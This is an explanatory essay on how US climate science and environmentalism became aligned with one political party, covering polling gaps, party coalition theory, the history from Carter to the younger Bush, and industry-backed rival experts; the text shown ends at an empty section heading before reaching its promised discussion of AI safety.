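# How non-partisan scientific and technical fields become politically aligned: climate change, other cases, and AI safety

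## What it means for a field to become politically aligned

Around 1990, Democrats and Republicans in the United States worried about global warming to virtually the same degree, according to the Gallup polls compared in *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013). By March 2026, only 6% of Republicans worried "a great deal" about it, a record low according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, while a majority of Democrats did (UPI, 2026). Agreement among climate scientists grew stronger over the same period.

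An expert community becomes politically aligned when it begins with support across party lines and the public comes to see it as belonging to one side. An expert community consists of the people who share technical knowledge of a subject and the institutions, journals and advocacy groups through which they speak. Its political coding is the public's association of its subject, claims or profession with one political side. Climate science in the United States has an unusually long record of polling, and people in younger fields have studied it for lessons. One of those fields is AI safety, the research and policy community that works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems.

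### Political, partisan and distrusted

A subject is political when it calls for government decisions. It becomes partisan when parties take opposing sides on those decisions. The division is deeper when supporters of one party also lose trust in the experts and stop believing what they report as fact.

Clean air was a political issue in 1970, but hardly a partisan one. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) recounts that the Senate passed that year's amendments to the Clean Air Act with no votes against, and that only one member of the House declined to support them. In 1990, further amendments, aimed at acid rain and ozone depletion among other problems, passed the Senate with 89 votes and the House by 401 to 25. Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator, voted for them, and Jim Inhofe, then a Republican congressman, cosponsored them. In 2014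 McConnell objected to environmental regulation, arguing that Congress had a duty to rein in the Environmental Protection Agency. In 2015 Inhofe, by then a senator, disputed climate scientists' findings, throwing a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming.

Voters can hold one of these positions without the other. In 1998 Stephen Klineberg, Matthew McKeever and Bert Rothenbach found that liberals and conservatives reported similar levels of worry about environmental problems but differed more over policy. The opposite combination exists too. In the Pew Research Center report *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, Kennedy and Pula (2026) found that 54% of Republicans want the United States to join international climate efforts, although only 21% think human activity is the main reason for warming. At least 33% of Republicans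 therefore favour joint action on a problem they do not blame mainly on people.

A field whose findings imply that new laws are needed cannot keep its subject out of politics, so the subject becoming political is not evidence of a mistake. Partisan disagreement over remedies may be an ordinary part of democracy. Loss of trust in the field does more damage, because it leaves the parties without agreed facts to bargain from.

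### How researchers measure alignment

The usual measure of political alignment in public opinion is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer to a question. Its size depends heavily on the wording. Gallup asks whether warming is caused by pollution from human activities or by natural changes, and in 2026 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans chose human activities, a gap of 62 points. Pew found a gap of 54 points in the same month, but it also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they are not sure, and it counts independents who lean towards a party as that party's supporters. When interviewers asked in 2024 whether humans were at least *partly* responsible, 92% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans agreed, a gap of 25 points, according to Resources for the Future's *Partisan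 Views*. A single figure for the partisan gap on climate therefore means little, and comparisons over time are safe only where pollsters have repeated the same question.

Legislators' votes provide a second record, going back to 1970. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental advocacy group, scores members of Congress by how often they vote for the position it favours. Guber notes in a 2017 review that by 2013 the two parties' average scores were more than 70 points apart. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, looked only at House votes on climate legislation from 2007 to 2021 and found the parties almost as divided as they could be. They also looked at the spread within each party, which an average conceals. More than one in six House Democrats voted against the Waxman–Markey bill, a plan early in the Obama administration to cap emissions and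 trade permits, and it passed the House only with Republican votes. The Inflation Reduction Act, the climate law of 2022, passed both chambers on party lines.

Congressional votes are a poor guide to public opinion, however, because politicians divided over the environment well before their voters did. Studies of Congress in the 1970s already found Democrats voting for environmental measures more often than Republicans, while studies of the public in the same years found that party explained little of the variation in people's views. An advocacy group's scores also depend on which bills come to a vote, which party leaders strongly influence.

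To measure trust, interviewers name an institution or profession and ask how much confidence people have in it. *Crises and Political Polarization* (2022) tabulates such answers by party for 1994 to 2018. Questions about trust are easy to confuse with others that merely mention science. In January 2026, Hayley Smith of the Los Angeles Times reported a Pew poll in which 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans said the United States was losing ground to other countries in scientific achievement. In 2023, under a Democratic president, Republicans had been more pessimistic, at 44% to the Democrats' 37%. Such a fast reversal probably reflects feelings about the government of the day more than trust in scientists. Disbelief in human-caused warming is a better but imperfect sign of distrust, because some people who reject the claim may not know how widely scientists agree on it.

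### Five decades of American opinion

The longest series comes from the General Social Survey, which NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, has run since 1972. Its interviewers ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each of a list of problems. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-1998* (Smith, 1999) gives the wording of the environmental item as "improving and protecting the environment". The series therefore measures support for environmental spending in general, not belief in climate change, which few Americans had heard of before 1988.

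In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to answer "too little". *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reports that support then rose sharply in both parties during the 1980s. It rose more among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the decade. During the 1990s and 2000s, a wide gap opened as Republican support fell steeply and Democratic support held roughly steady.

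Accounts of the early years differ. The Society Pages (2014), a sociology site, summarised the study behind these figures, by Aaron McCright, Chenyang Xiao and Riley Dunlap, as showing a gap that held steady from 1974 to 1990 and grew only afterwards. Sampling error may explain some of the difference. AP-NORC's *Americans Are Dissatisfied with the Government's Spending Priorities* notes that a typical survey round before 1994 had about 1,500 respondents, so the gap in any one year could be off by several points. Both accounts date the lasting split to the early 1990s, and Mother Jones' *When Did Republicans Start Hating the Environment?* reports that the parties' voting scores in Congress diverged at about the same time.

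A more serious complication is that support for environmental spending varies with the president's party. Sorensen's *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House* describes a study in which the sociologists Erik Johnson and Philip Schwadel analysed the same survey from 1973 to 2014 and separated the effects of age, generation and period. Support dropped under Carter, Clinton and Obama, mainly because Republicans turned against the spending, and recovered under Reagan and the elder Bush. Johnson said the divide at the time of the study was about as wide as it had been in 1980, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 10 points in the late 1970s. Even so, comparing 1990 with 2010 partly means comparing opinion under a Republican president with opinion under a Democratic one.

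On climate change itself, that pattern no longer explains much. Republican worry reached its record low under a Republican president. The share of Republicans who told Pew that the federal government is doing too little to reduce the effects of climate change has also changed little from one president to the next. It was 35% in 2018, during Trump's first term, 29% in 2023 under Biden, and 31% in 2026 with Trump back in office. The gap between the parties on this question has never been narrower than 51 points.

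McCright and colleagues' party figures from the General Social Survey end in 2012. The closest recent match is a Gallup question on whether the country does too little to protect the environment. In 2025, a record 91% of Democrats said it does too little, and the gap between the parties was the widest yet (Yi and Brenan, 2025, *Poll: More Americans Think U.S. Doing Too Little on Environment*). For climate change, Gallup and Pew have repeated several questions often enough to show how the gap has changed. The figures for worry in 2000 and 2017 come from The Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, an essay on how politicians' messages divided the public.

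| Question | Early gap (points) | Later gaps (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worries "a great deal" about global warming | 14 (2000) | 49 (2017); 58 (average since 2017) | The Breakthrough Institute; Gallup |
| Effects of warming have already begun | −1 (1998) | 35 (2008); 54 (2026) | Guber; Gallup |
| Human activity is the main cause (two choices) | 20 (2001) | 62 (2026) | Gallup |
| Human activity is the main cause (four choices) | 46 (2016) | 54 (2026) | Kennedy and Pula |
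| Government does too little on climate change | 54 (2018) | 56 (2026) | Kennedy and Pula |

The minus sign in the second row means that in 1998 Republicans were one percentage point more likely than Democrats to say that warming had begun. Over the next ten years, the Democratic figure rose from 46% to 76%, while the Republican figure fell from 47% to 41%, so most of the early widening came from Democrats. The same is true of the past decade in Pew's data, where the share naming human activity as a cause rose from 66% to 75% among Democrats and from 20% to 21% among Republicans. On environmental spending, however, Republican views were the ones that shifted in the 1990s. The common summary that Republicans turned against climate science is therefore incomplete.

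Guber's 2013 study measured the change by adding up each person's worry about six environmental problems, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 18. She estimated that a liberal Democrat would score 1.03 points higher than a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and sex in 1990, 2.13 points higher in 2000 and 4.46 points higher in 2010. Party, ideology and those traits together explained 2% of the variation between people in 1990 and 16% in 2010, so even then most of the differences in worry had other sources. But the gap on global warming was already wider than the gap on any other national problem in Gallup's 2010 poll, including illegal immigration and health care.

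The partisan gap on the environment has remained among the widest. AI Impacts reports that when Gallup compared 24 issues in 2023, the choice between protecting the environment and developing energy tied with government-guaranteed health care for the widest gap. General polarization has pushed the American parties apart on many subjects, but it cannot by itself explain why they moved so much further apart on this one than on most.

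### How a gap can widen when nobody changes their mind

A gap in concern between Democrats and Republicans may widen partly through sorting, the growing match between party and opinion. Sorting can happen because people change their opinion, with Democrats becoming more concerned and Republicans less, or because they change their party.

The gap between the parties on climate change can widen without anyone changing their mind about it, because people can switch parties. Suppose 60 of 100 Democrats and 50 of 100 Republicans are concerned about climate change, a gap of 10 points. If 15 concerned Republicans become Democrats and 15 unconcerned Democrats become Republicans, each party still has 100 supporters, but 75 of the Democrats and 35 of the Republicans are now concerned, a gap of 40 points.

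Something like this happened in the United States. For much of the twentieth century, the Democratic Party contained many conservative white Southerners, and the Republican Party had a moderate wing, strong in the Northeast, that voted for environmental laws. By the 1990s, both groups had largely disappeared from their parties. As Mother Jones observes, the Republicans who answered the General Social Survey in 1996 were not the same people as those who answered it in 1974.

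National totals help a little in judging how much of the gap came about in this way. In the example, the number of concerned people is 110 out of 200 both before and after the swap. Real totals have sometimes been similarly steady, as in Pew's surveys since 2016, where the share of Americans who blame warming mainly on human activity has stayed between 45% and 53%. But a total could equally stay flat because two groups of similar size changed their minds in opposite directions, and researchers can distinguish the two cases only by interviewing the same people repeatedly.

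An exchange of supporters between the parties does not explain all of the record. If the parties are equal in size, a swap lowers one side's figure by as much as it raises the other's. From 1998 to 2008, belief that warming had begun rose by 30 points among Democrats but fell by only 6 among Republicans. Gallup counts independents separately, which complicates the comparison, but so lopsided a change suggests that many people had changed their minds or that new voters with different views had replaced older ones. Evidence on political opinion in general also suggests more than an exchange. *Charting multidimensional ideological polarization across demographic groups in the United States* (2023) finds that between 1992 and 2020 supporters of both parties moved away from the centre, while opinion within most groups, though not among Republicans, became more varied. Trading supporters could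 not produce both changes, because it leaves the overall spread of opinion unchanged.

Some explanations for the rest of the change focus on party coalitions, the organised groups whose demands a party adopts in return for support. Others focus on opponents who build a rival body of experts, or on party cues, the signals politicians give about which position belongs to which party. There are also explanations based on identity-protective reasoning, in which people weigh evidence so as to reach their own group's conclusion, and on opinion cascades, in which a few early choices determine what later people do. A final group focuses on the experts' own political conduct.

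## How climate science and environmentalism became allied with one party

American politicians divided over the environment before their voters did, as has happened on other issues. The political scientist David Karol (2018) gives the example of abortion in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*. Until the mid-1980s, Republican voters were slightly more likely than Democrats to favour abortion rights, although Ronald Reagan and other Republican leaders had already come out against them, so those leaders cannot have been following their voters. It therefore helps to start with the organised groups whose support politicians need when explaining how environmentalism became a Democratic cause.

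### How parties take up an issue

In *A Theory of Political Parties*, Bawn, Cohen and colleagues (2012) argue that American parties are better understood as coalitions of interest groups and activists than as teams of politicians who want to win elections, which is how political scientists often describe them. Bawn and colleagues call these groups and activists policy demanders. Each group wants something from government that most voters care little about. The groups agree on a joint programme, insist on candidates who are committed to it and work to get them elected.

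Bawn and colleagues use an example from earlier work on legislatures to show why groups with little in common would combine. Three legislators each propose a bill that benefits their own district by 3 and harms each of the other two by 1. If they all vote according to their own district's interest, every bill loses by two votes to one and every district gets 0. If all three bills pass, each district gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. But if two legislators agree to support each other's bills and reject the third, their districts get 3 − 1 = 2 each, while the excluded district loses 2. The two gain only as long as they keep voting together, so they have a reason to form a lasting alliance. Bawn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to groups that choose candidates.

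They then imagine a country without parties. Shepherds want a tariff on imported wool, teachers want schools, coffee growers want a road and the clergy want to restrict alcohol. The four groups back a single candidate, and each gets part of what it wants. When the government bans Sunday drinking, saloon keepers win over the teachers and coffee growers, who have their own complaints, and form a rival party with them. After several elections, people see the two programmes as natural expressions of opposing worldviews. But a view on wool tariffs does not imply a view on Sunday drinking, and one party holds both positions only because the shepherds and clergy made a bargain.

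In this theory, groups concentrate on nominations because elected officials are hard to supervise. A group can count an official's votes, but it cannot easily tell how hard the official worked for a bill behind the scenes. Before a nomination, several candidates compete for money and volunteers, and the group can pick one who already shares its aims.

Karol, in *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), applies the theory to the environment and distinguishes several ways a party changes position. In "coalition maintenance", politicians change position to keep a group that already supports them. In "group incorporation", they do so to bring in a new group. Incorporation tends to be slower, because some established politicians do not welcome the newcomers and the party does not change fully until those politicians are replaced. On subjects that lack organised groups, politicians may appeal directly to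 the wider public. Karol argues that Democrats gradually incorporated environmentalists, while Republicans turned against environmentalism mainly to keep the support of businesses that regulation would hurt.

Those businesses' ties to the Republicans were much older than the environmental movement. Manufacturers had leaned Republican since the party backed protective tariffs in the nineteenth century, and labour unions had become the core of the Democratic coalition by the 1930s. Democrats could therefore meet environmentalists' demands more easily, despite some conflict with the unions. Karol concludes that a partisan split was likely once the modern movement arose, though the theory does not predict exactly what each party would say. Not every new issue divides the parties from each other. Campaigners for women's suffrage won over politicians in both parties, and the prohibition of alcohol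 divided each party internally until its repeal in 1933.

Groups also change when they join a coalition. As Karol describes, environmentalists came to support immigration reform, sided with unions on trade and joined campaigns over judicial appointments. Each gave conservatives another reason to see the movement as belonging to their opponents.

Other theories give politicians more of the initiative. Protect Democracy's *How Did We Get Here* contrasts the group-centred theory with one in which ambitious politicians make the decisions and offer policies to groups in return for help winning elections. Bawn and colleagues concede that evidence to settle the matter is hard to find. On climate change, a politician seems to have acted before the groups did.

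### Research budgets and campaign promises, 1977 to 1992

In the late 1970s, climate change was not associated with either party. Spencer Weart, in a history of climate science published by the American Institute of Physics, recounts that President Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, signed a law in 1978 creating a small national climate programme. But Carter's administration was trying to expand coal production because of the oil crises, and its energy secretary was openly sceptical about global warming. When the Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental organisations, surveyed its local groups in 1976, they gave climate change a low priority if they mentioned it at all.

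The alliance between climate scientists and Democrats began with a dispute over research money. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 planning to cut research on carbon dioxide. That year, NASA climate scientist James Hansen published a study that found global temperatures had been rising, and the New York Times reported it on the front page. The Department of Energy then broke a promise to fund Hansen, who had to lay off five people.

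Scientists rallied behind Al Gore, a Democratic congressman from Tennessee. As a student, Gore had attended lectures by Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to study global warming. Gore and a few others in Congress held hearings on the proposed cuts, hoping to embarrass the administration. The modest press coverage was enough to make the administration give up the worst of the cuts, although some important programmes had already ended. Weart writes that the fight "cemented a relationship" among leading climate scientists, environmentalists and Democratic politicians.

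Gore's voting record had not suggested he would take on this role. *Keeping score on the environment* (Dykstra, 2021) reports that in 1980 he scored only 35 out of 100 on the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard, while Newt Gingrich, who later led the Republicans to victory in Congress, scored 50. Weart suggests that Gore was sincerely worried about warming but also saw a political opportunity, because the environment was one of the few subjects on which Reagan's policies disturbed a large majority of voters. The scientists were defending their budgets against a Republican administration, so unsurprisingly they found their allies among Democrats.

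Environmental groups took up climate change as a main cause only in the late 1980s. In the summer of 1988, during a severe drought, Hansen testified in the Senate that he was 99% certain global warming had begun. According to Jeffrey Heninger's *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* (AI Impacts, 2024), many climate scientists thought the evidence was not yet that strong and disliked Hansen's combative tone, and a few objected publicly. Climate change was useful to campaigners because people who wanted to protect tropical forests, save energy or reduce air pollution could all present their proposals as ways to cut carbon dioxide.

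Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, was open about this advantage. He wanted supporters of energy conservation to "ride the global warming issue" because he thought conservation would be the right policy even if the theory of warming proved wrong. Many conservatives already saw environmental worries as a cover for more government regulation, and remarks like Wirth's probably strengthened that suspicion.

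Republicans did not yet consistently oppose action on climate change, however. The Reagan administration did much to create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. In the 1988 presidential campaign, both candidates promised strong action on warming. The Republican, George H. W. Bush, told supporters in Michigan that environmental problems were "not a liberal or conservative thing", as Time's *Climate Change Used to Be a Bipartisan Issue. Here's What Changed* recounts. He promised to counter the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect" and to hold a global conference on the subject.

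Bush did hold a conference as president, but officials left out the Chinese, whom he had promised to invite, and briefing papers warned cabinet members not to say "global warming" or "greenhouse effect", according to an extract from the book *Fire and Flood* in Time. In 1992, Bush supported the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set up the system for later climate treaties. The Senate approved it without a roll call, as it normally does when nobody doubts the result. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so many senators from both parties must have supported it. Environmentalists complained that Bush had pushed for a weaker text, and the League of Conservation Voters called him "the single biggest obstacle" to the convention, according to Down To Earth's *Environmental issues are rapidly coming into focus in the US presidential compaign*.

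By then the League had been taking sides in presidential elections for over a decade. In 1976 it called Carter "outstanding" and the Republican president, Gerald Ford, "hopeless", but did not formally endorse Carter. It endorsed him in 1980 because it saw a threat in Reagan, who had sided with a western movement against federal control of land. Karol notes that the League has endorsed every Democratic nominee since.

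The Sierra Club was more hesitant. Before it endorsed Bill Clinton and Gore in September 1992, it had endorsed only one presidential ticket, Walter Mondale's in 1984 (Los Angeles Times, *Clinton Admits Knowing of Uncle's Help*, 1992). It had therefore endorsed no one for president in 1988, when Bush's promise to be the "environmental president" was apparently enough to keep it neutral. In 1992 the club's president, Anthony Ruckel, accused Bush of abandoning that pledge.

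### The energy tax, the 1994 election and Kyoto

Early in Clinton's presidency, his administration proposed taxing energy by its heat content, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The tax would have applied to energy rather than carbon dioxide, though people sometimes remember it as a carbon tax. It exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but not nuclear and hydroelectric power, which also produce very little carbon dioxide.

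The tax was very unpopular, so the administration offered exemptions to some industries to win votes. Each exemption weakened the tax and encouraged other industries to ask for the same treatment, without increasing support in Congress. The administration eventually settled for a much weaker tax on gasoline. Coalition theory explains this failure. The industries that would have paid the tax had organisations to defend them, while the benefits would have been spread thinly over people who had none.

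In 1994, Republicans won the House of Representatives for the first time in 40 years, and some members who had supported the energy tax were hurt politically by it. The tax was one of several issues. The National Rifle Association was campaigning against a ban on assault rifles, and Gingrich ran a national campaign instead of the separate local races Republicans had run before. AI Impacts does not estimate how many seats Democrats lost because of the tax. Still, Republican politicians had won a large victory after opposing an environmental measure. Around the same time, an industry group called the Global Climate Coalition and several conservative think tanks began supplying them with arguments.

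The next conflict was over a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions, which governments were due to negotiate in Kyoto in 1997. Before the meeting, the Senate unanimously passed a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any treaty that restricted developed countries but not developing ones. Gore, by then vice president, flew to Kyoto to save the negotiations, and the resulting protocol placed no limits on developing countries. The administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate.

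Heninger is unsure whether to blame the Senate for leaving the negotiators too little room or the administration for ignoring the Senate. Every Democrat who voted supported the resolution, which does not fit a simple account of two opposed parties. As late as 1997, senators from both parties were unwilling to accept a costly treaty that exempted competitors. The public was dividing more clearly by party. Between surveys taken before and after the debate, strong Democrats moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans moved away from it.

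The Republican position was still not fully settled in 2000. George W. Bush promised during that year's campaign to regulate carbon dioxide, then dropped the promise soon after taking office and rejected the Kyoto Protocol. His opponent, Vice President Al Gore, lost West Virginia, until then a Democratic stronghold, after opponents there portrayed him as an environmentalist who would destroy coal jobs. Winning the state could have made Gore president, according to Time.

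### What the voting records add

The League's average scores for each party show how far members of Congress moved apart. The House figures below come from Dykstra, and the Senate figures from Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*.

| Year | Chamber | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | House | 54 | 37 | 17 |
| 2000 | House | 77 | 17 | 60 |
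| 2017 | Senate | 93 | 1 | 92 |
| 2019 | House | 95 | 13 | 82 |

*Gap widens between Dems, GOP in new green scorecard* (Cama, 2024) notes that the League overwhelmingly supports Democrats. The League also chooses which votes to count. This may exaggerate the gap somewhat, but it could hardly produce a change of this size.

Some of the change came from geography. In 1971 and 1972, energy and mining workers made up 0.40% of the constituents of Democrats in Congress and 0.27% of the constituents of Republicans. By 2015 and 2016, the shares were 0.24% and 0.74%, because the South and its oil states had become Republican. But when Karol compared senators from different parties who represented the same state, the gap between their voting records was about as wide as the gap between the parties in the whole Senate, and it grew in the same way. This suggests that geography was not the main cause.

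Legislators' personal backgrounds also lost most of their influence. In the early 1970s, younger and better-educated members of Congress were more likely to vote with environmentalists, and voters with the same traits were more likely to agree with them. Age and education still predicted voters' opinions in 2016, but they had mostly stopped predicting votes in Congress, where party mattered far more. Karol infers that some legislators no longer vote according to their own beliefs, though he calls the inference speculative. The group-centred theory predicts this, since it holds that politicians answer to the groups that control nominations.

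Campaign donations show the same pattern, though the industry figures start only in 1990. That year, oil and gas producers gave 62% of their contributions to Republicans and coal companies gave 59%, even though Democrats had controlled the House for decades and businesses often donate to whoever is in power. Commercial banks, for example, gave slightly more to Democrats. The energy industry was therefore already leaning Republican before Clinton took office, and by 2016 it gave overwhelmingly to Republicans.

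### Was the split avoidable?

In the AI Impacts history, Heninger attributes the partisan split to decisions by particular people. Belief in small government did not by itself require Republicans to oppose environmentalism. Reagan and the elder Bush supported international environmental agreements while arguing for smaller government, and the British Conservatives, who had moved in a similar direction under Margaret Thatcher, continued to support environmentalism. Environmentalists found a powerful ally in Gore and "did not seriously try" to find a Republican of similar standing, which left the fossil fuel companies free to ally with the Republicans. Most conservative think tanks took no public position on climate change until about 1996, so Heninger believes that environmentalists might have won some of them over. The energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol then gave Republicans policies that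 were easy to attack. *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of the argument, describes Republican politicians as "still receptive" when environmentalists neglected them.

Critics have replied that the evidence for this neglect is thin. Heninger shows what Gore and Clinton did, but gives little evidence about what environmental groups did, which Republicans they failed to approach or how those Republicans would have responded. A think tank that has not taken a position may be open to persuasion, or it may not be interested. Heninger also argues largely by elimination, finding other explanations insufficient and concluding that the alliances were responsible. This is a weak way to establish the cause of a historical change, because several causes that are each insufficient alone can be enough together.

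At least some environmentalists did work with Republicans. A lobbyist for environmental causes in Washington from about 1990 to 2001 recalls that most environmental issues had strong supporters and opponents in both parties. The lobbyist built coalitions across party lines in Congress, worked closely with conservative and libertarian organisations such as the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and won some battles. By 2001 these partnerships were breaking down because many partners feared that cooperation would damage their reputation, fundraising and access to politicians. The lobbyist also remembers conservative activists such as Grover Norquist pressuring people to conform.

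This is one person's memory, but it supports Heninger's claim that conservatives were open to cooperation in the early 1990s and contradicts the claim that environmentalists dealt with only one side. It also suggests that outreach was not enough to prevent the split. Later support from prominent Republicans did not stop the gap between the parties from growing either. In the 2000s, Senator John McCain co-sponsored a national plan to cap emissions and trade permits, and Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger introduced one in California. But they acted after the alliances had formed, so their experience does not show what a Republican champion could have achieved in 1990.

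Another explanation is that the split came from a conflict of interests that outreach could not have removed. A power company can install equipment to reduce acid rain and keep burning coal, but large cuts in carbon dioxide emissions threaten the sale of coal and oil. On this account, the conflict broke out in the 1990s because governments were proposing the first policies that would have seriously hurt fossil fuel producers. This explanation fits the timing as well as Heninger's does, and Karol explains why the producers would have turned to the Republicans.

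The clash of interests makes a fight very likely, but the fight need not follow party lines. Coal miners' unions were part of the Democratic coalition, and Byrd and other Democrats from coal states opposed climate policy for years without leaving their party. Climate change could have divided both parties internally, as prohibition did. Karol's comparison with other countries suggests one reason it did not. American elections make it very hard for a third party to win seats, so environmentalists who wanted influence had to work within one of the two large parties or persuade both.

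Heninger's timing is also open to question. Heninger describes an abrupt change in Congress in the early 1990s, but Karol finds that party had been growing in influence on environmental votes since the late 1970s. The League's first presidential endorsement and the fight over research cuts came in 1980 and 1981, and in both cases environmentalists or scientists were reacting to Reagan. Republicans had thus helped push them towards the Democrats ten years before Heninger believes the mistake occurred.

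Some partisan division therefore seems to have been likely from about 1980. Better-designed laws and more Republican allies might have narrowed or delayed it, and a Republican president who kept the promises of 1988 might have done more than either. Nobody has shown that environmentalists could have prevented it through their own choices.

### Jobs and class

In *The Smoke and the Spoils*, Hultgren (2025) asks why opposition to environmental policy appeals to ordinary workers. According to Hultgren, industry's most powerful argument over the past fifty years has been that environmental protection takes away working people's jobs. In this account, presenting a choice between jobs and the environment has done even more than denying climate science to build the movement against environmentalism.

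Hultgren explains this through class, which depends on a person's role in production. Owners buy labour, and workers have to sell theirs. Competition forces owners to keep costs down, so their class interests conflict with environmental protection even when individual owners love nature. Workers need both a wage and clean air, but their employers can present the two as alternatives. In 2019, Donald Trump praised a new Shell plastics plant in Pennsylvania to an audience of construction workers. A contractor's memo had warned them that they would lose overtime pay if they stayed away. Some residents welcomed the plant's jobs in a region that had lost much of its industry, while others moved away because they feared its pollution.

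This account helps to explain why attacks on Gore worked in West Virginia, where many voters were Democrats and had little reason to trust business lobbies. It explains the timing less well. Owners had the same interest in low costs in 1970, when Congress passed the Clean Air Act amendments almost unanimously. Hultgren answers that governments sometimes regulate against the wishes of business during social upheaval, and that the environmental laws of the late 1960s and early 1970s came out of such a period. That does not explain the 1990 amendments, which also passed easily. Class does not determine party either, since many centrist Democrats supported the plans for a plastics industry around the Pennsylvania plant.

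Conflicts over jobs and profits also don't explain why the parties split over the science itself. A coal miner or an oil company can oppose an energy tax while accepting that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Exxon's own researchers were studying climate change in the 1970s. Republicans could have kept accepting the science and argued only about the cost of acting on it, as senators from both parties did in 1997.

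## How opponents build a rival body of experts

Arguing only about cost is risky for opponents of regulation, because voters who accept that a danger is real may decide that an expensive remedy is worth it. According to *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states*, opponents learned this in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration attacked environmental rules directly and provoked a backlash. They concluded that undermining the science behind the rules would work better.

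Politicians and company executives cannot easily dispute scientists' conclusions on their own authority, so they need scientists who will. This usually starts when a proposed policy threatens an industry, or when scientists' criticism threatens a weapons programme. The industry or the programme's supporters then find people with scientific credentials who disagree with most of their field, and offer them money, a publisher or an audience. Once congressional committees and journalists present the disagreement as having two sides, a party can cite experts for a position that few researchers hold. Some of the scientists who took this role in the climate debate had first done so in a dispute over nuclear weapons.

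### Physicists and nuclear weapons

American physicists had great political influence after the Second World War. In late 1945, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb organised against the May–Johnson bill, which would have given the armed forces a large role in controlling atomic energy. They formed the Federation of American Scientists, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and lobbied in Washington. Congress dropped the bill and passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian commission in charge. The campaign was political but not partisan, since President Truman, a Democrat, had at first supported the bill.

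J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, became chairman of the new commission's scientific advisory committee. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled it a few months later. Under President Eisenhower, a Republican, the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and in 1954 a board held a hearing on whether to restore it. The charges cited both his past associations with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, the bomb's best-known advocate among physicists, testified that he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands. The board accepted that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against him, and the commission agreed, four to one.

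Many physicists shunned Teller afterwards, but politicians who wanted new weapons kept asking for his advice. One of them was Ronald Reagan, who in March 1983 announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to protect the country from nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Critics called it "Star Wars". Thousands of academic scientists and engineers pledged to refuse money from the programme. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that researchers would need at least ten more years to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could defend against nuclear missiles.

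Because so many physicists opposed the plan, its supporters needed physicists of their own. In 1984 Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute in Washington to defend the plan. Seitz was a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, Nierenberg directed a leading oceanographic institution, and Jastrow had founded the NASA institute that James Hansen later ran. *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap, 2003) cites the journalist Sidney Blumenthal's finding that the campaign for missile defence gave the conservative movement its own scientific and technical elite. The movement later used some of the same people in environmental disputes.

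Experts could reasonably disagree about missile defence, because the shield depended on technology that did not yet exist and the decision to build it was partly a question of strategy. An institute that argued the minority view could therefore improve the debate. The institute's founders were in a weaker position when they turned to atmospheric science, because other researchers could check their claims against measurements.

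### The turn to climate change

In 1989 the institute's three founders published *Scientific Perspectives on the Greenhouse Problem*, which argued that changes in the sun could explain much of the warming so far. This view was less eccentric then than it later became, because many climate scientists still thought Hansen had declared too early that global warming had arrived. McCright and Dunlap accept that the evidence was more uncertain then. But the institute kept disputing the science after 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported a discernible human influence on the climate.

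Also in 1989, fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition to oppose climate policies that they said would damage the economy. AI Impacts reports that the coalition spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions. It also says the industry persuaded the Marshall Institute to begin publishing sceptical work in 1991. That is less likely, because the institute had already published its 1989 report and its founders had their own reasons for distrusting environmental regulation.

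*Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2011), the best-known account of climate denial, centres on these scientists. It argues that a loose group of senior scientists with connections in politics and industry misled the public for four decades, using similar methods on one subject after another. Seitz, for example, had supervised medical research grants for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. On this view, the scientists only had to make the question seem open, because legislators would delay action as long as it did.

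Oil and gas companies helped fund the Marshall Institute, according to *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism*. But in the same article, NASA climatologist Claire Parkinson objects that people are too quick to assume the oil industry has bought any scientist who disagrees with the mainstream. A company can fund someone who already holds a convenient opinion, and the money then affects who gets heard without changing what that person believes.

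The later history of the Global Climate Coalition also suggests that money was not the only motive. DuPont and BP left in 1997, Shell in 1998, Ford in 1999, and General Motors, Texaco and DaimlerChrysler in 2000. The coalition disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks hardly changed their position in those years. McCright and Dunlap explain that companies adjust when their commercial interests change, whereas the think tanks were defending free markets and limited government on principle. This helps explain why the dispute over the science continued after many large companies had abandoned it.

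### What the think tanks published

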